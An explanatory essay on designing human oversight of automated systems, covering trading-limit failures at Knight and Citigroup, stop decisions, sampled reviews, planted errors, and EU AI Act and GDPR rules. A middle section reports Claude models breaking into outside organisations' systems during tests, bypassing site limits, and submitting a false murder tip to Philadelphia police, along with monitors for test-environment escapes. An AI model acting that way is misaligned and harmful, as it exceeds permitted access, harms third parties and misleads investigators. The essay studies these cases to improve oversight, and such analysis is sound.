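The company can estimate how many needless halts a limit would cause by replaying last year's refunds. But if orders and refunds then double, the $1,000 limit will halt the program about as often as a $500 limit would have before. Staff will probably raise the limit in a hurry, and may never lower it again.

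Citigroup's trading system suspended sales of a share if the price moved by more than 5% after the order arrived. When markets became volatile at the start of the Covid pandemic in March 2020, staff raised the threshold to 15%. Nobody had reviewed the new threshold when the mistaken basket of sell orders went through more than two years later, and it suspended only eight of them. The FCA found that a 5% threshold would have suspended more orders and reduced the sales. The bank restored the 5% threshold four days after the incident.

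A company could avoid this by giving every emergency change an expiry date, so that the old limit returns unless someone renews the new one. It should also investigate any limit that is never triggered. The process may be safe, or the limit may be too wide or disconnected, like the one on Knight's account. The company can find out which by sending deliberately faulty orders through a test copy of the whole system. The PRA criticised Citigroup for testing its systems one by one, which could not show how a mistaken order would pass from one to the next.

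### Deciding to stop

Some failures stay within every limit, so people also need a way to stop the system. Stopping is worthwhile if:

> chance of a serious fault × loss that stopping prevents > chance of a false alarm × cost of a needless stop

Knight lost an average of about $10 million a minute, or $100 million every ten minutes. If disconnecting the router for ten minutes by mistake would have cost $1 million in lost business, stopping would have been worthwhile once the chance of such a fault exceeded about 1%. Instead, technicians searched for the cause while the router kept trading. The SEC found that Knight had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. When a stop costs much less than a fault, staff should stop the system before diagnosing the problem.

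An employee who will be blamed for a needless stop weighs the decision differently. If staff stop the system whenever the chance of a fault is just over 1%, about 99 in 100 of those stops will be false alarms. If the company penalises people for them, staff learn to wait for proof. It should judge a stop by what the person knew at the time, and accept some false alarms as normal.

The right to stop a system is also useless to someone who doesn't know that anything is wrong. At Citigroup, a desk that normally monitored other orders was covering for absent colleagues. It received 284 alerts about the basket and didn't pass them on. When the market fell, the desk's staff called trading desks and checked the news to find out why. A second team's software filtered out most of the suspension alerts, and that team sent an e-mail 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the orders.

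The trader noticed a problem at 09:07, on a different screen, but needed several attempts to cancel the orders and finished at 09:10:30. At the average rate of selling, about $350 million of the sales happened in those three and a half minutes. A single button that halted all of one trader's orders could have saved most of that time.

Restarting a system can require more authority than stopping it, because a needless stop usually does less harm than resuming a faulty process. The delivery company might let any dispatcher halt the program in a district, but require a supervisor to confirm that someone has found the fault before the program restarts.

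### A safe fallback

Stopping helps only if the fallback state is safer than carrying on. Knight's technicians tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly. This left the old, faulty function in control of those servers too, and they began to send unwanted orders. Returning to the previous version of a program is often sensible, but Knight had not tested whether the old version was safe.

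Google's cooling system falls back on rules that operators already know. In the Trane experiments, the older controller ran every second day, so the staff had regular evidence that it still worked. When comparing the controllers, Luo and colleagues left out the two hours after each handover because the effects of one could carry over to the other. A fallback may also need time to bring a process under control, and whoever stops a system should allow for that.

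Stopping can be dangerous for some systems, as the stalled robotaxis in San Francisco showed. The delivery company's fallback is manual dispatch, which needs 17 dispatchers to keep up with normal demand. If only three are on duty, they can make 180 assignments an hour, so the stop button should also limit new orders to about that rate. Otherwise, unassigned orders will pile up and customers will be left waiting.

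## Checking decisions afterwards

Some faults never reach a limit. The delivery company's program underestimates travel times in one district, which causes ten bad assignments a day. A dispatcher sees each one as a single late courier, but an analyst who reads the week's records sees 70 late deliveries in the same district and can work out why.

The analyst also knows how each delivery turned out, which nobody could know when the program made the assignment. Engineers who correct the travel times save $100 a day from then on, compared with the $10 that a dispatcher saves once by moving an order.

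But the analyst can't undo the 70 bad assignments, which have already cost $700. The price of relying on later checks is:

> harm before the correction = errors per day × loss per error × days until the correction takes effect

A weekly review is good enough for a fault that costs $100 a day. If the fault injured one courier a day, seven injuries would happen before the review, so the company would also need a limit or a live check.

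### How many decisions to check

Suppose a careful check of a past assignment takes two minutes and costs $0.80 in wages. Checking all 10,000 of a day's assignments would cost $8,000, four times what the bad ones cost, so the analyst checks a random sample.

If a share p of the program's decisions is wrong, the chance that n randomly chosen decisions are all right is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. So if the analyst finds no errors in n decisions, the company can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below:

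> 3 ÷ n

For example, checking 300 cases costs $240. If the analyst finds no errors, the error rate can be put below about 1%, provided the analyst recognises every error. If the analyst overlooks half of them, the rate can only be put below about 2%.

At the program's 2% error rate, a sample of 300 would contain about six errors, which is compatible with a true rate of anywhere from 0.7% to 4.3%. By the gain formula, having dispatchers review every assignment is worthwhile only if the error rate is above 3.3%, so a sample of 300 is too small to show whether full review is worthwhile. A sample of 3,000 would cost $2,400 and, with 60 errors, would narrow the range to between 1.5% and 2.6%.

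### Looking for rare disasters

Random samples are nearly useless for estimating the risk of rare disasters. To show that fewer than one assignment in 100,000 ends in disaster, the analyst would need to check 300,000 assignments and find no disasters, which means checking every assignment for a month.

The company will usually hear about disasters without the analyst's help, so the analyst can add more by finding dangerous decisions that ended well by luck. Suppose the program sends one courier a day through floodwater, and one in ten of these couriers is harmed. A random sample of 300 assignments has only a 3% chance of including such a trip. But if all these trips are among the 100 assignments a day that weather warnings mark as risky, a random sample of 300 from that group has a 95% chance of including at least one.

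A sample weighted towards risky cases exaggerates the overall error rate, so the analyst has to correct for the weighting. In the next example, the program has flagged 500 doubtful assignments, and the analyst checks more of those than of the rest.

| Group | Assignments a day | Checked | Errors found | Estimated errors a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 500 | 200 | 40 | 100 |
| Not flagged | 9,500 | 100 | 1 | 95 |
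| Total | 10,000 | 300 | 41 | 195 |

Errors make up almost 14% of the sample but only about 2% of the day's assignments. The estimate is fragile because almost half of it depends on a single error. If the analyst had found two errors in the second group, the estimated total would have been 290. The company should therefore keep checking a fair number of assignments that look safe, which also shows whether it is classifying the right assignments as risky.

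### Anthropic's late discoveries

Anthropic's idea of which cases were risky turned out to be incomplete. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations during tests. It had found these incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts (records of what a model did) in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet.

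The search missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Staff came across them in August while assembling records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. The transcripts included a fourth incident, from January.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, first filtering for signs of internet access, such as web addresses. This left 9.2 million, about 2% of the total. Claude reviewed those and found no further incidents as serious as the four.

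A less serious case took ten weeks to find. On 18 July, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was from the Philadelphia police, about an unsolved murder. The model filled in the tip form, writing that it recalled "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* notes that the page didn't describe a suspect.

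Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, according to the police statement in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia*. The company took 72 days to discover the tip and another nine to report it. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

*Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that the police didn't know about the tip until Anthropic told them. They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam. The spam label kept the tip away from investigators, but it also meant that nobody complained. Companies learn of many errors from complaints, so an error that harms nobody at first can last longer than one that does.

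Comparing the model's actions with its instructions might not have revealed the problem either. Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* quotes the company's admission that these instructions "did not rule out form submissions". To catch the false tip, a reviewer would also have had to ask whether the action made sense.

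Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes this and other unintended actions on real websites and reports that the cases found so far had minimal real-world impact. The company stopped the testing process that had produced the tip and cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Cutting off access should prevent similar incidents in those evaluations even if reviews are slow, but it also rules out tests that need real websites.

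Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a narrower safeguard, an automated check for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When the check detects either, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

### Planting errors

A company also has to check its reviewers. Wei You Pan, an executive at the software company MongoDB, argues in *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed* (The Business Times) that banks need evidence of where human review catches serious problems and where it only adds delay. Pan cites a McKinsey finding that human oversight made up 70–75% of the variable running costs of an AI agent for banking customers.

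One way to get this evidence is to plant known errors and count how many the reviewers catch. Airports do this with software that adds stored X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs to the images of passengers' bags. Real weapons are so rare that screeners would otherwise seldom find anything or learn how well they were doing.

*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that screeners at one European airport detected 88% of planted threat images. Earlier studies found rates of about 80% to 90%. Anthropic's testers blocked only 13.6% of the dangerous commands planted in their coding sessions. Screeners are trained for this one task, see planted weapons often, and get feedback on each one.

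The 88% may overstate screeners' performance, because some planted images look wrong. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 of them, deliberately including extra images that screeners had missed. After correcting for this, they found that 34% looked badly placed or showed an unrealistic scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for weapons projected onto loose items in a tray, but 8% for weapons projected onto bags. Even if screeners caught every unrealistic image, an overall rate of 88% would mean that they caught about 82% of the realistic ones, so the unrealistic images can't account for most of their success.

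Planted images can also help employers decide how long people should work. European rules require screeners to take a break or change tasks after 20 minutes. *Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2023) reports a four-month study in which 22 screeners could continue for up to an hour, while 19 others stopped at 20 minutes. The share of threats detected stayed stable when the workload was low or average, but when it was high, screeners worked faster and missed more. An employer might therefore do better to shorten shifts at busy times than to apply one limit all day.

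In the United States, screeners who fall below a secret monthly target must retrain, according to *Aviation Security*, a 2016 report by the government's auditor, GAO. Officials also test working checkpoints by having someone try to smuggle a real prohibited item through. These tests cover the equipment and the whole search, whereas a planted image tests only the person at the screen.

Someone also has to use the results. GAO found that individual airports had not sent complete planted-image results to the national database, which made the results less useful for improving training.

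The delivery company could plant five bad assignments a day among the 500 that dispatchers review. If dispatchers caught 60 of the 100 planted over 20 days, their true catch rate would probably be between 50% and 70%. The company would still have to measure the spoil rate separately, because a dispatcher who rejected everything would catch every planted error.

### Withholding corrections at random

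Planted errors show only how well people catch the mistakes that someone thought to plant. To find out whether people's corrections improve results, a company can withhold some of them at random, as Zalando did with its managers' discounts, and compare the outcomes. It can do this continuously on a small scale instead of running a single experiment.

In the earlier referral example, dispatchers changed 64 of the 500 flagged assignments a day, for an average gain of $8.75 per change. If the company ignored a random tenth of these changes and let the program's choice stand, it would lose about $56 a day, or $1,120 over 20 days. Assuming results vary with a standard deviation of $15, it would then know the average gain to within about $2.70. That is precise enough to show that the changes help, and the company would notice if a later version of the program made them worthless.

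The comparison leaves out the time dispatchers spend on review, because they review every flagged assignment whether or not the company uses their answer. It also misses the effects on later orders that nobody changed. The company could measure both by switching off review for whole districts on randomly chosen evenings, but it would need more evenings to get a clear answer.

To test corrections that may prevent an injury, the company should plant errors instead.

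### What a log must contain

A reviewer can judge an action fairly only if the log shows what the system and the people around it knew at the time. Otherwise, the reviewer may blame a sensible decision for an unlucky result. A useful log entry for the delivery company might look like this:

| What the log records | Example | What a reviewer can judge from it |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions, limits and program version | Version 41, bicycle limit 12 kg | Whether the program was allowed to do this |
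| Information available at the time | Order weight 0 kg, courier 900 m away | Whether the facts were right |
| Options and intermediate estimates | Courier A 14 minutes, courier B 15 minutes | Whether the choice followed from the facts |
| What the person saw and did | Weight not shown, dispatcher approved after 4 seconds | Whether the person could have caught the error |
| Action and result | Courier A refused the load, delivery 25 minutes late | How much harm followed |

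The log entry about the person should record what they could see, as well as what the software produced. A log stating that Citigroup's trader received 711 warnings would be misleading, because only 18 were on the screen.

In the Philadelphia case, an entry with only the words "form submitted" would have looked harmless. A reviewer needed the text of the tip and the page it referred to. Anthropic could also use the transcript to judge why Claude had acted. In the company's view, Claude seemed to be creating example content, not trying to deceive anyone.

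Gaube and colleagues say that if an air traffic control program predicts an aircraft's path wrongly, experts should be able to look up the wind estimates and route calculations behind the prediction. They also want logs that nobody can alter and tools that replay an incident. In their example of automated insulin delivery, the device records glucose levels and doses, but if the patient's exercise or illness isn't in the log, a reviewer may blame the program for a dose that was reasonable given the data it had.

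### Who may change the system

Checking decisions afterwards helps only if the findings reach someone who can act on them. In *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production*, Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde (2026) reviewed 44 studies of how companies could monitor and audit AI systems in use. The methods often covered isolated parts of the job, such as detecting or documenting a fault, but rarely connected warnings from a running system to a person accountable for responding. Many of the studies also described prototypes that nobody had tested in realistic conditions.

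In Gaube and colleagues' air traffic example, controllers and their supervisors can override the AI's advice or switch off a faulty tool at once. Developers retrain the models using records of which recommendations controllers accepted and rejected. Compliance staff, who are separate from operations, can demand evidence, order corrections or suspend a system. Changes often have to run in simulation for several weeks without an incident before controllers use them.

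This arrangement lets the people closest to the danger stop a system quickly, while permanent changes take longer and need evidence from many cases. The delivery company could make one named manager responsible for permanent changes and require an answer to each of the analyst's findings by a fixed date. Engineers would test a change on last month's orders before using it on new ones.

Once the engineers had corrected the travel times, the analyst would check 300 new assignments in that district. The engineers shouldn't do this check themselves, because they have an interest in finding that their correction worked.

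## Responsibility and the law

Some reasons for keeping a human reviewer would hold even if the system made fewer mistakes than anyone who could check it. The gain formula often implies that a company should remove its reviewers, but it leaves these reasons out because it counts only errors.

### Reasons that do not depend on accuracy

Suppose the delivery company's program sends a courier into floodwater and the courier is badly hurt. Even if human dispatchers would have caused more such injuries, the courier can reasonably expect someone to explain what happened, pay compensation and change the process. A program feels no shame and loses nothing in court. A company can pay, but its departments can blame one another, so it helps to name one person who must answer for the harm. People also tend to take more care when they expect to answer for harm.

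Naming a responsible person works only if that person could have acted differently. If the company names a dispatcher who couldn't see the flood warning, the courier has someone to blame but no explanation, and future couriers are no safer.

People also want someone to appeal to. If the program suspends a courier for repeated lateness, the courier may have information that the program lacks, such as that a bridge was closed all week. Many people would want a hearing even if they lost, because being heard is part of fair treatment, and an employee who can only read the program's decision aloud can't give them one.

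Appeals don't require a person to approve the original decision. If one assignment in 500 led to an appeal and each appeal took ten minutes, the company would spend $80 a day on them, compared with $1,000 for reviewing every assignment in advance.

Some decisions are choices between values, which better predictions can't settle. In a power shortage, a grid company may have to choose which district loses electricity first. A program can estimate how many homes and businesses each choice would affect, but not how much a cold flat matters compared with a closed factory. The strongest argument for human judgement here is that the people affected should be able to influence the priorities, for example through an elected government or a regulator that answers to one. The engineer on duty has no more right to set them than the program does, so the engineer's approval doesn't make the choice legitimate.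 A body that does have that right, such as the regulator, can set the priorities before a shortage happens.

These are good reasons to have a responsible manager, an appeals process and legitimate rule-makers, but they don't require a person to approve each decision in real time.

### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, argues that when an automated system fails, the person closest to it can take the blame, although they may have had little control over what happened. This protects the system and the company behind it, much as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside.

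One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The autopilot switched off after ice blocked the airspeed sensors, and the pilots put the aircraft into a stall. They made serious mistakes, but the automation they relied on had also left them little practice for such a moment. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, quotes Elish on this crash in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). Elish argues that people are bad at taking over at the last minute in an emergency, so designers shouldn't create jobs that depend on it.

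The EDPS wants investigators to look beyond the individual. If a controller misses a critical alert, investigators should ask why the system left the controller with so many alerts and why the procedures gave too little guidance, rather than why the controller didn't act. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar complaint about the Tempe crash, after which criminal liability fell on the operator and not on Uber.

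Excusing every operator would be a mistake, though. Some are careless, and they would have less reason to pay attention if their employer always took all the blame. Elish's argument is strongest where an ordinary, attentive person would have failed too.

### Does requiring oversight make things worse?

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) reviews 41 such policies and concludes that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them. Requiring human oversight can then do harm, because it makes a flawed system look safe enough to use and lets its developers and the agency using it shift responsibility to the overseer. Green argues that agencies should instead have to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both to public review.

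One answer is the EDPS's view that oversight is one of several complementary measures and that systems should be rigorously tested before use. But the EDPS also concedes that organisations may test less thoroughly because they expect a person to catch the errors, which is part of Green's point.

Another answer is to design oversight on the assumption that overseers will sometimes fail. The EDPS summarises a 2023 proposal by Laux under which organisations would justify their use of a system, rotate overseers, involve several people in decisions and publish the results of tests of their oversight. Affected people could also go to court. The proposal overlaps a good deal with Green's.

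Some overseers improve decisions, as the child-welfare staff in Allegheny County did when the software underestimated a family's risk. Green's argument is therefore strongest against rules that require human review without requiring evidence that it helps. Simply abolishing such rules could leave people worse off, because an agency might drop the reviewer and keep the flawed system.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

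The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk. The table follows the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 14*. "Provider" means the company that develops or sells the system, and "deployer" means the organisation that uses it.

| Paragraph | What it requires |
|---|---|
| 1 | Providers must design the system, including its screens and controls, so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use |
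| 2 | Oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse |
| 3 | Oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context; the provider builds them in, specifies them for the deployer to carry out, or both |
| 4(a) | Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour |
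| 4(b) | They must be able to remain aware of automation bias |
| 4(c) | They must be able to interpret the output correctly |
| 4(d) | They must be able to decide not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output |
| 4(e) | They must be able to intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state |
| 5 | If a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical traits, two qualified people must each confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for police, border and asylum work |

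Only paragraph 5 requires people to approve individual results. For other systems, someone monitoring them with an override and a stop button might be enough, if that matches the risk. The abilities in paragraph 4 also apply only "as appropriate and proportionate". No one could apply 4(d) to each order from a trading program that decides in milliseconds, but a person could still decide not to use the program.

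Paragraph 4(e) requires the system to stop in a safe state, as well as to have a stop button. A driverless car that stops in front of an ambulance, for example, has not stopped safely.

The weakest requirement is 4(b), because people can know about automation bias and still show it. Article 14 also doesn't set a minimum catch rate or a maximum spoil rate. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that it is hard to set clear standards for when oversight is effective or when an overseer understands a system well enough. A provider could therefore supply good training material and a working override without knowing whether overseers catch any errors. Planting errors would be one way to test whether they do.

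Article 14 of the EU AI Act puts its duties on companies, not on the individual overseer. Article 26 requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Neither article determines whom a court should blame after an accident.

### When Article 14 applies

Article 14 does not apply to any system yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in July the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it, mainly because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

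It will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the areas listed in Annex III of the Act, which include employment and critical infrastructure. From 2 August 2028 it will also apply to AI in certain products covered by the safety laws in Annex I.

Systems already on the market by those dates are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. The exemption includes new units of the same model. But providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed. A private company could therefore indefinitely keep using an unchanged shift-scheduling program that was put on the market in November 2027. Companies update AI systems often, so they will probably argue with regulators about which updates count as significant.

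### Which operational systems are high-risk

Article 14 won't apply to many of the systems in the earlier sections. Annex III doesn't cover algorithmic trading, which has its own rules, or the pricing of ordinary goods. The EU plans to put similar requirements for cars, trains and aircraft into each sector's own laws, and the 2026 amendments moved machinery into this group.

In critical infrastructure, a system is high-risk only if it is a safety component. The amended Act excludes systems that serve only purposes such as efficiency or convenience, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. In the workplace, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 57* lists as high-risk those systems that allocate tasks based on individual behaviour or personal traits.

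The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) came out in May, before the amendments became law, so the details may change. The table shows some of the Commission's draft examples for infrastructure and, in *Employment*, for work.

| System | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Adjusts traffic lights to live traffic | Yes |
| Analyses traffic flow without changing anything itself | No |
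| Controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre | Yes |
| Predicts the load on a digital network | No |
| Forecasts electricity demand | No |
| Allocates shifts using workers' punctuality, ratings and refusals | Yes |
| Sets ride-hailing drivers' pay using their ratings and speed | Yes |
| Tracks parcels and alerts an employee to problems | No |
| Suggests delivery areas to couriers | No |

A small difference can decide whether a system is classed as high-risk. In its draft, the Commission accepts that wrong forecasts of imbalances on the power grid could affect the grid's stability, but it does not class the forecasting system as high-risk because it sees no direct link to harm.

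The delivery company's program would probably be high-risk if it gave the best orders to couriers with high ratings, or fewer orders to those who often refuse, but probably not if it chose couriers only by their location and vehicle. The company couldn't avoid the high-risk classification by having a dispatcher approve each assignment. Under the draft guidelines, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, human involvement has no effect on whether a system is high-risk.

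### Article 22 of the GDPR

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, already restricts some automated decisions. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly serious way. A poor courier assignment is almost certainly too minor, but permanently closing a courier's account probably isn't.

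The article allows such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. Where a company relies on a contract or consent, the person must be able to give their own view, contest the decision and have a human intervene.

Under guidelines that European data protection authorities adopted in 2018, a company cannot avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the system decides. For human involvement to be meaningful, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. A dispatcher who can see only the program's recommendation would not meet this standard.

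In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on credit scores that SCHUFA, a German credit-rating company, calculated and banks used to decide whether to lend. The court held that producing the score can itself be an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if the bank relies heavily on it. The same reasoning might apply if a delivery platform's managers nearly always closed the accounts that a risk score picked out.

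### The EDPS conditions

The EDPS report gives a fuller account of what effective oversight needs, though it doesn't interpret the law. It takes four conditions from a 2024 analysis by Sterz and colleagues and illustrates them with examples of failures.

The first two, a way to override the system's decisions and enough information to judge them, mostly concern the software.

The operator must also be free to use the override. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers could change the result, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some local managers discouraged or banned changes.

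Finally, the operator needs what the EDPS calls fitting intentions, which means trying to reduce the risks to the people affected. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, an automated system compared welfare claimants' reported income with tax records and issued debt notices. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but their targets rewarded volume, so many processed them without a proper review.

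Good intentions are hard to ensure when the employer wants something else. The EDPS describes an experiment with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending, some of whom saw recommendations from an AI system. They were no more likely to follow fair recommendations than unfair ones, and they often put the company's interests ahead of fairness.

The EDPS lists time separately from the four conditions, among the things organisations must provide. In real-time work, it could easily be a fifth condition.

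### How much the person's answers matter

Chiodo and colleagues classify human involvement by how far it can change the result. They borrow from the theory of computation, in which a machine can consult an outside source called an oracle, and treat the person as the oracle. A question to that person counts as "real" only if different answers can lead to different results, and the option of halting the machine doesn't count.

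| Type | What the person can do | Example at the delivery company | Who influenced the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | Let the machine continue or stop it | Dispatcher accepts or stops a proposed assignment | Easy to trace |
| Endpoint action | Answer one real question, at the end | Dispatcher chooses one of three couriers | Easy to trace |
| Involved interaction | Answer several real questions along the way | Dispatcher sets priorities, sees a draft plan, changes a vehicle and asks for a new plan | Hard to trace |

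Whether a monitor is trivial is separate from Baum and Laux's distinction between a gate and a switch. An approver who can only say yes or no is a gate, because nothing happens without their approval, but is also a trivial monitor, because they can't choose a different result.

In principle, a fixed series of questions can be equivalent to one large choice. Twenty yes-or-no questions distinguish 2²⁰, or about a million, plans. The machine could instead list them all and let the person pick one. Nobody could use a list that long, so how a system divides up a decision matters in practice.

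Chiodo and colleagues prefer involved interaction. Each question reveals something about what the machine is doing and gives the person a chance to reject an unfair factor. They think the law should require more of it, since trivial monitoring can hardly count as "meaningful" or "effective". But their argument is theoretical and doesn't show that people who answer more questions prevent more harm. Involved interaction also suits slow decisions better than fast ones. Answering five ten-second questions for each of the 10,000 daily assignments would take the delivery company's dispatchers 139 hours a day. And stopping a machine can be very valuable, as Knight Capital's losses showed, even though it counts as trivial in Chiodo and colleagues' classification.

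More interaction also makes it harder to decide who is responsible. After a long exchange, both the dispatcher and the program have shaped the plan, and it may be impossible to tell whose contribution caused the accident. Chiodo and colleagues call this an unavoidable trade-off between explaining a decision and assigning responsibility for it. Good logs could ease the trade-off by letting the company rerun the program with one of the dispatcher's answers changed, to see whether it would still have sent the courier into the flood. The test is less conclusive if the new answer would have led the program to ask different questions.

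When responsibility for a harm can't be traced, Chiodo and colleagues suggest that courts could learn from British asbestos cases. Some workers had developed a fatal cancer after several employers exposed them to asbestos, and nobody could tell whose asbestos had caused it. The court made each employer liable in proportion to the exposure it was responsible for. A similar rule could stop companies from escaping liability just because the cause is unclear, but a dispatcher's influence on a program is much harder to measure than years of exposure.

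### Putting the duty on an organisation

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, an organisation has to take responsibility for how a car drives before the car can count as self-driving in law. This "authorised self-driving entity" will usually be the manufacturer or the software developer. If the car drives dangerously, regulators can fine the organisation or withdraw the car's authorisation.

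The person in the driver's seat, the "user-in-charge", generally can't be prosecuted for the way the car drives itself. They remain responsible for other things, such as insurance, and must be fit to take over. If the car signals them to take control, it must give them enough time to do so, and they become responsible for the driving when that time ends. The car must also be able to deal safely with a user who doesn't respond. For journeys without a user-in-charge, a licensed operator has its own duties.

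The Act became law in May 2024, but most of it depends on further regulations. In 2025 the government said it aimed to have the full system in place in the second half of 2027. Courts have therefore had little chance to test how well it protects users from blame. One likely dispute is whether a particular warning gave the user enough time.

### A test for responsibility

The British rule suggests a general test for responsibility. A person should answer for a harm only if they knew or should have known of the danger, had enough time to prevent it, and had the authority to act. If one of these conditions was not met, responsibility should pass to whoever could have provided the missing information, time or authority.

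| What happened at the delivery company | What was missing | Who should answer |
|---|---|---|
| A packer sees that a load is too heavy for a bicycle, has a working button to report it and doesn't press it | Nothing | The packer |
| A dispatcher approves the same load on a screen that doesn't show weights | Information | The managers who chose the screen |
| A dispatcher receives a flood warning three seconds before a courier reaches the water | Time | The managers who planned the warnings |
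| A courier sees that a street is dangerous, but the app blocks any change of route | Authority | The managers who set the rule |

In the first case, managers may share responsibility if they discourage reports by paying packers only for finished orders. In the second, the supplier should be responsible if it knew that the program misread weights and told nobody.

People sometimes miss information through their own fault, for example by watching television on duty. The test should therefore be what an ordinary person doing the job properly would have noticed. If few people could stay alert in the working conditions, the employer who created them should share the blame.

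Dispatchers can fairly be held responsible only if they have enough time for each case. A dispatcher who receives 500 referrals an hour has about seven seconds for each, so a company can't fairly blame them for overlooking one detail, even if it was on the screen.

The test could leave no employee responsible if each one lacked information, time or authority. Responsibility then belongs to the organisation, which decided what its staff could see, how fast they had to work and what they were allowed to change. The organisation should be able to name a manager who had the power to change those arrangements.

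A company can apply the test before anything goes wrong. For each serious harm it can foresee, it names the person who is supposed to prevent it, then checks on an ordinary busy shift whether that person would see the danger, have time to act and be free to do so. If not, it should change that person's job or make someone else responsible for preventing the harm.
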